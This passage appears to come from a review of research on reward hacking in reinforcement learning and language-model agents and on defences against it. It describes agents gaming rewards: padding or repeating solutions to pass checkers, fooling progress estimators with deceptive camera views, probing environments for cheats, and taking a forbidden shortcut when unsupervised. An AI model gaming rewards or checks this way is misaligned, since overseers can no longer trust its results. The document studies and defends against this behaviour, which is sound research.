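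This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When all attempts fail, the division magnifies small extra rewards, just as it magnifies milestone scores. Cutting the extra reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 made no difference, because the division cancels the weight. When Wang removed only the division, the agents did about as well as agents without the extra reward.

Wang's prediction score was a poor measure of progress, since an agent can predict its observations perfectly by staying somewhere uneventful. Hu and colleagues cite this result and argue that their reward is safe because it measures exact progress towards the correct answer. They also write that the reward's weight cancels in groups where every attempt fails. That would be true under the GRPO formula they give, which divides by the group's standard deviation, but their description of the training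 mentions only subtracting the group's mean, which would not cancel the weight of 0.25. If their training didn't divide by the standard deviation, their results don't show that the reward would be stable under standard GRPO.

Before accepting an environment, they also tried 14 ways to cheat in it, such as submitting empty files, copying the input or looking for the hidden answers. All of these had to score zero with both the progress scorer and the *verifier*, the program that decides whether the work passes. The two programs share no code, so an error in one doesn't automatically appear in the other. Progress reaches 1 only when the verifier would accept the work. A trained agent may still find exploits that the researchers didn't think of.

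### Rewarding only the result

Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, take the opposite position. They leave an agent's language model unchanged and train a controller for the agent's *harness*, the software that organises how the model works on a task. At each step, the controller chooses an operation such as retrieving information, calling a tool, or checking, revising or submitting a draft.

Yi and Song prove a version of the invariance theorem for tasks with a fixed maximum number of steps and γ = 1. The potential may differ between steps, provided it is zero at the end. They then set the potential to zero everywhere and reward only the quality of the final result.

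A bonus for good working habits can provably change which policy is best. Suppose an agent gets a result worth 0.90 if it submits a draft immediately, but 0.88 if it checks the draft first, because checking uses time it needed elsewhere. With a bonus of 0.05 for checking, the agent would get 0.93 for the worse result. Without the bonus, it learns to check only where checking tends to improve the outcome.

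They lost nothing by leaving out the potential. Their method learns from stored attempts and gives an attempt more weight if its result was better than the average for the same task, with every decision in the attempt weighted equally. If all attempts at a task start in the same state, potential-based shaping changes their rewards by the same amount, so the change cancels out here too.

The controller raised the quality of results by 18.2 percentage points on a customer service benchmark, 13.2 on database tasks and 10.0 on coding. Each test used only 20 new tasks, and the same scoring procedure provided both the training rewards and the final scores. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning what scores well under that procedure.

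The method also can't discover strategies missing from its stored attempts. If every stored attempt at a task got the same score, they would all have the same weight, and the controller would simply imitate them.

This happens less often than it would with a pass-or-fail reward, because the final score gives partial credit. A research answer, for example, earns separate marks for correctness, evidence, citations and format. The two projects differ less than they first appear to, because Hu and colleagues' total reward also depends only on the final state of the work and whether it passes, although training distributes the credit over the turns. In both projects, the task reward can give credit for an incomplete result.

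### Does every added reward invite cheating?

Yang and colleagues argue that each added reward gives the agent something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer opportunities. The padded maths solutions and Wang's collapsed agents support this. So does the history of process reward models, in which each remedy stopped one exploit but left the agent free to find another.

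A single reward for the final answer can fail too. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which combined step scores with answer checks, the model began writing long, repetitive solutions that the checker counted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Yang and colleagues also note that a model can reach the right answer for the wrong reasons, which a reward for the answer alone wouldn't discourage.

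An added progress reward is therefore most justified when most groups contain no success and a program can check the intermediate results against a known answer. It becomes less justified as the agent improves, because training can then use the pass-or-fail reward to compare successes with failures. Hu and colleagues kept the progress reward's weight at 0.25 throughout training and didn't tune it. A designer could instead reduce the weight to zero once most groups include a success. An agent that had learned to settle for nearly finished work would then receive no reward for it.

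## What protects the progress estimate itself from being gamed?

No defence protects a progress estimate completely, but four can make it harder to exploit. A training program can lower the reward where several estimates disagree, correct the estimate on the agent's own attempts, exclude suspicious experience from training, or hold back parts of the reward until the agent is competent. Each defence relies on something the designer already trusts, such as a starting dataset without exploits.

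### Why rescaling doesn't repair a wrong estimate

In the earlier example, the robot holds a block so that its cameras can't see the gap, and the model estimates its progress at 0.96. The model estimates only 0.90 for the position from which the robot could actually finish. No increasing function of the estimate can reverse this order, and a bonus for passing 0.95 rewards only the deceptive position. Keeping the reward between 0 and 1 limits how much the robot can gain from the error, but it still gets more reward in the deceptive position. Multiplying the reward by a factor that is low only in that position would fix the order, but a designer who knew about the position could correct the estimate instead.

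Such mistakes matter more because an agent learns by seeking high rewards, which draws it to states where the estimate is too high. Suppose 100 positions all have a true progress of 0.5, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors average about zero, but the highest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 0.75. An agent seeking the highest reward will settle on that position.

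Progress models are especially vulnerable to gaming because most of them learn from recordings of successful attempts. An untrained agent acts almost at random, so it soon reaches states that no recording contains, where the model has to extrapolate.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) trained a reward model on early experience without exploits, froze it, and let agents learn from its output. In five of seven simulated tasks, these agents did as well as agents trained on the true reward. But in one of ten runs with a four-legged robot, the agent exploited errors in the frozen model. The agent's predicted return rose far above anything it could achieve, while its true performance collapsed.

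### Lowering the reward where estimates disagree

Networks that learn the same task from different starting points tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to differ where they don't. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses this as a warning sign. Five estimators predict the value of each action, and three simulated annotators rate its reward. The agent chooses the action with the highest

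J(s, a) = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here μ is the average predicted value, σ_m is the standard deviation of the five predictions, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the three ratings. With Singha's settings of λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + σ_m + σ_h.

Suppose the robot values a move to the real position at 0.90, with a total disagreement of 0.1, and a move to the deceptive position at 0.96, with a total disagreement of 0.4. The scores are 0.82 and 0.69, so the robot correctly chooses the real position. If the total disagreement between the estimators were 0.1 for both moves, the deceptive one would score 0.87 and the robot would choose it. A larger λ wouldn't help, because both values would still be divided by the same number.

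The method therefore fails when all the estimates are wrong in the same way. Singha assumes that errors are small wherever disagreement is small, but five networks trained on the same misleading images can share a mistake. *Robo-Dopamine*'s check on its own comparisons has the same weakness. Singha adds the annotators partly because the networks can agree on a wrong answer, but people watching through the same camera may be wrong too.

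The formula also fails for negative values. Dividing −1 by 2 gives −0.5, so strong disagreement raises a bad action's score. Singha proves that disagreement lowers the score only when the value is positive.

In the main test, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal that gives a reward of 10, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. A trap gives a reward of 4 per visit, although visiting it harms the true objective. The table shows visits to the trap after training.

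| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 16.2 |
| Disagreement measured but not used | 13.5 |
| Discount based on annotators only | 9 |
| Discount based on estimators only | 4 |
| Discount based on both | 0 |

Including annotators made this test too easy. Their ratings are centred on the true reward, and one annotator's are five times as noisy at the trap as elsewhere, so by design their disagreement reveals the trap. The version without annotators better indicates how well the method could handle an unknown exploit.

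The agents also seem to have avoided traps without completing the task. On a larger grid with three traps, the method cut trap visits over the last 100 episodes from about 4,290 to 274. The remaining 2.7 visits per episode earned about 11 points, and step penalties took away at most 8. The average reward was only 1.23, which is too low to include the 10 points for reaching the goal.

### Correcting the estimate on the agent's own attempts

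A program can also retrain the progress model while the agent learns. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on videos of experts. From images of the start, the present and the goal, the model predicts how far along the present image is. The prediction is a normal distribution, and the reward is its mean minus 0.4 times its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that grows with the distribution's spread.

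During reinforcement learning, the model continues to train on the expert videos with their original labels. It also trains on images from the agent's attempts, where the target is lower than its current prediction:

target = 0.9 × current prediction

Ayalew and colleagues call this *push-back*. If a deceptive position appears only in the agent's attempts, nothing stops its progress estimate from falling. Ten full corrections would lower an estimate of 0.96 to 0.33.

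Real successes appear in both sets of images, so the expert labels hold their estimates up. Suppose a share q of the training images of some state come from the agent, and the experts' label for that state is L. If the network can treat the state separately from others, its prediction μ settles where the two pulls balance:

(1 − q)(L − μ) = q · 0.1μ

When half the images come from the agent, μ is 0.91 times the correct label. When nine out of ten do, μ is 0.53 times the label. The method therefore lowers μ for real successes too, and it does so most where the agent spends most of its time.

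This may have happened when Ayalew and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with 100 expert recordings for each. Push-back helped most with opening a door and using a hammer. But when the arm only had to reach a point, its return peaked early and then fell, and it fell less without push-back. The researchers suspect that push-back was penalising behaviour that already resembled the experts'. That would make sense if the arm reached the target early and stayed there, since it would then add many images of success to the agent's share.

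They also used their model to help real robots learn from recordings, half of which were failures. The model stayed frozen in those tests, so the good results are not evidence for or against push-back.

*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) uses the same kind of progress model but pushes its predictions on the agent's attempts towards zero progress and high uncertainty. The designer has to tune the strength of this push. The paper uses the estimated progress as a potential and cites the guarantee for potential-based shaping.

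The guarantee doesn't help here because there is no task reward to preserve, and so nothing to outweigh a wrong progress estimate. If the potential is set to zero at the end, every policy has the same return. If the final potential is not set to zero, the agent's return depends on its estimated progress when the run stops, so the estimate becomes the whole objective.

The agent learned to press a button, open a door and close a window, one after another. Its success rates were 98.8%, 73.5% and 72.6%, compared with 98.5%, 71.3% and 68.4% for the strongest earlier agent designed for such sequences. These small gains are partly due to the methods that Tan and colleagues added to stop the agent forgetting earlier tasks. In a separate, more relevant comparison, the agent did substantially worse at closing the window without the push. Estimated progress also stayed low during a failed attempt,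 but an attempt that failed while looking successful would be a harder test.

The main gap in both methods is an attempt that only looks successful. If the deceptive position produces the same images as a real success, the model can't lower its estimate for one without lowering it for the other. The expert videos that keep the estimate high for real successes then keep it high for the exploit too.

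### Refusing to learn from suspicious experience

Opryshko and colleagues try to stop an exploit before the agent learns it. When a step brings an unexpected reward, their program makes two copies of the agent. Both copies train for the same number of updates, from 500 to 7,500 in the grid tests, but only one of them trains on the new step. The program then runs each copy for n steps and computes

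R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

Here R is a learned reward model and Q is the agent's estimate of later rewards. Both stay frozen during the comparison. If the copy trained on the new step scores lower on average, the program discards the step and restarts the episode. Otherwise the agent keeps the step and can learn from it.

In one test, an agent that has learned to earn rewards by moving a box up discovers a cell that pays a spurious reward of 5. Triggering the cell repeatedly moves the box down. The reward model was trained without this reward, so it gives a low score to the copy of the agent that pursues it. In another version, the agent can collect the 5 without hindering the box, and the program accepts every step, so it doesn't reject rewards just because they are unexpected.

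If the scores with and without a step are each within ε of the true returns, the difference between them can be wrong by at most 2ε. Accepting the step can then lower the true return by at most 2ε, and the program never rejects a step that would raise it by more than 2ε. This limit applies to each decision separately, so many small losses could still add up. ε may also be large in unfamiliar states, where protection matters most.

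Agents trained with screening performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward in all seven tasks, while ordinary agents exploited the proxy. But the frozen reward model alone was enough in five of those tasks. The clearest evidence for screening comes from a task in which an agent can take a forbidden shortcut when its supervisor is absent. With only a frozen reward model, nine of ten agents did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward. With screening, agents matched those trained on the true reward.

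#### The clean starting dataset

The method needs an initial set of experience that contains no exploits. Otherwise, the reward model learns the false reward as readily as the real one, and in the experiments screening then made no difference. For the grid tasks, the researchers collected this experience in versions with the exploit removed. For the simulated robots, they used random movements, which almost never triggered the exploits. A designer can do the same only if they know the exploit in advance or it is hard to find by accident.

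The clean data also has to resemble what the agent encounters later. The screening became less reliable when the researchers increased the number of supervisors from one to ten, a change that affected only how the scene looked.

Clean data doesn't help if the reward is badly designed. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not have stopped the boat that circled for points, because the reward model would have learned that those points were good. The same is true of the corridor that rewards the level of progress. Every visit to cell 3 gives a reward of 0.75, even in a dataset without loitering, so a copy that stood there forever would get an excellent score.

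Misleading observations can also make progress estimates wrong. In a gardening task, an agent can put a bucket on its head that makes every tomato look watered. Screening worked there only because the researchers gave the program a model of the world that tracked the real tomatoes. A robot that judges progress from camera images would need something similar.

To save time, the program checks only steps whose reward differs from the prediction by at least a set amount. In the grid tasks this was 0.05, with rewards scaled to between −1 and 1. An exploit that adds slightly less than 0.05 per step would escape the check, although at γ = 0.95 it could add nearly 1 to the return. Even with this shortcut, training the simulated robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

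### Waiting until the agent is competent

An agent that can already do a task has less reason to settle for an easy substitute. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, therefore train in two stages. The agent first learns from a base reward for the task, then from

r = r_base + w · r_aux

where r_aux covers secondary aims such as saving effort. The switch happens when a measure based on the agent's own value estimates has stayed past a threshold for long enough. The replay buffer stores both rewards for every step, so the agent can reuse its early experience after the switch.

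The researchers added a penalty for large actions to 15 simulated control tasks. An agent can avoid this penalty by hardly moving, as agents seem to have done when they had to spin an object with a finger. With a standard algorithm called SAC and w = 0.5, the average return was −118 when agents trained on the full reward throughout and 545 when they trained in two stages.

The results were less consistent across all the tasks. The two-stage method had a higher average on six tasks and a lower one on eight. Only two differences clearly exceeded the variation between runs, and both were gains. On a swimming-fish task, the average fell from −26 to −314. No agent on that task met the condition for switching stages, so none trained with the penalty that counted in their final score.

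Freitag and colleagues also trained a simulated mobile robot to reach a goal. Its base reward was 100 for arriving, plus a small reward for progress along a planned path. The second stage added rewards for smooth driving, the right speed and staying near the path. Two-stage training with SAC kept success rates high at every weight they tried, while ordinary training did much worse at high weights.

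This schedule changes what the agent learns first, but not which policy is best under the full reward. With w = 1, the secondary rewards can reach 3 per step, or a discounted total of about 285 over the 300-step limit at γ = 0.99. A robot that kept collecting them without reaching the goal could therefore earn more than the 100 it would get for arriving. The good behavior the robots had already learned may have kept them from finding such a policy, but they might still find one with longer training.

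The schedule also offers little protection when the progress estimate itself is easy to game. Progress is part of the base reward here, so the agent depends on the estimate most when the agent is least competent.

#### Testing rewards before using them

*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests candidate rewards before choosing between them. The program pauses training, makes a copy of the agent for each reward, trains each copy briefly, and compares the copies on a separate measure of success. Based on the results, the designer uses one reward throughout, switches from one to another, or avoids switching because the evidence is unclear.

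The comparison is unreliable at the beginning because a weak agent rarely reaches the states where the rewards differ. On a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet, an early reward that guided every step initially looked best, and one closer to the real task overtook it later. These were the results over eight runs:

| Training | Best success score | Final success score |
|---|---|---|
| Later reward only | 0.215 | 0.022 |
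| Later reward only, with extra training | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Early reward for 50 updates, then later reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Early reward for 100 updates, then later reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The extra training in the second row uses as much computation as the comparisons. It accounts for much of the improvement in the best score but none in the final score. Even the most successful schedule lost more than half of its best performance by the end, and doubling the first stage removed most of its advantage. No method succeeded in a cube-stacking task, so the methods could not be compared there.

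Unlike Freitag and colleagues' robot, this arm stops using the early reward, which limits the time it has to exploit that reward's errors. The later reward also needs monitoring, because an exploit may take longer to appear than the trial lasts. Wu and colleagues' method also depends on its measure of success. If that measure relies on a camera the agent can fool, the trials may select the reward that teaches the agent to fool the camera fastest.

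### What each defence has to trust

The defences trust different things, so a designer can choose according to what is reliable in a given project.

| Defence | What it trusts | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting by disagreement | Estimators that make different mistakes | A mistake they all share |
| Push-back on the agent's attempts | Expert videos that look different from failures | A failure that looks like a success |
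| Screening experience | Clean starting data and accurate predictions of what the agent's copies would do | An exploit that the original reward already favours |
| Two-stage training | The base reward and the agent's own value estimates | Errors in the base reward, or exploits found after the switch |
| Trying out rewards | A separate measure of success | Errors in that measure, or exploits that appear after the trial |

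Combining defences helps only if they don't depend on the same evidence. If every network, video and success check used the same cameras, the robot that hides the gap from those cameras could get past all the defences. A sensor under the block would give the designer an independent measure of success. *TEV* similarly uses separate programs to score progress and check the finished work.
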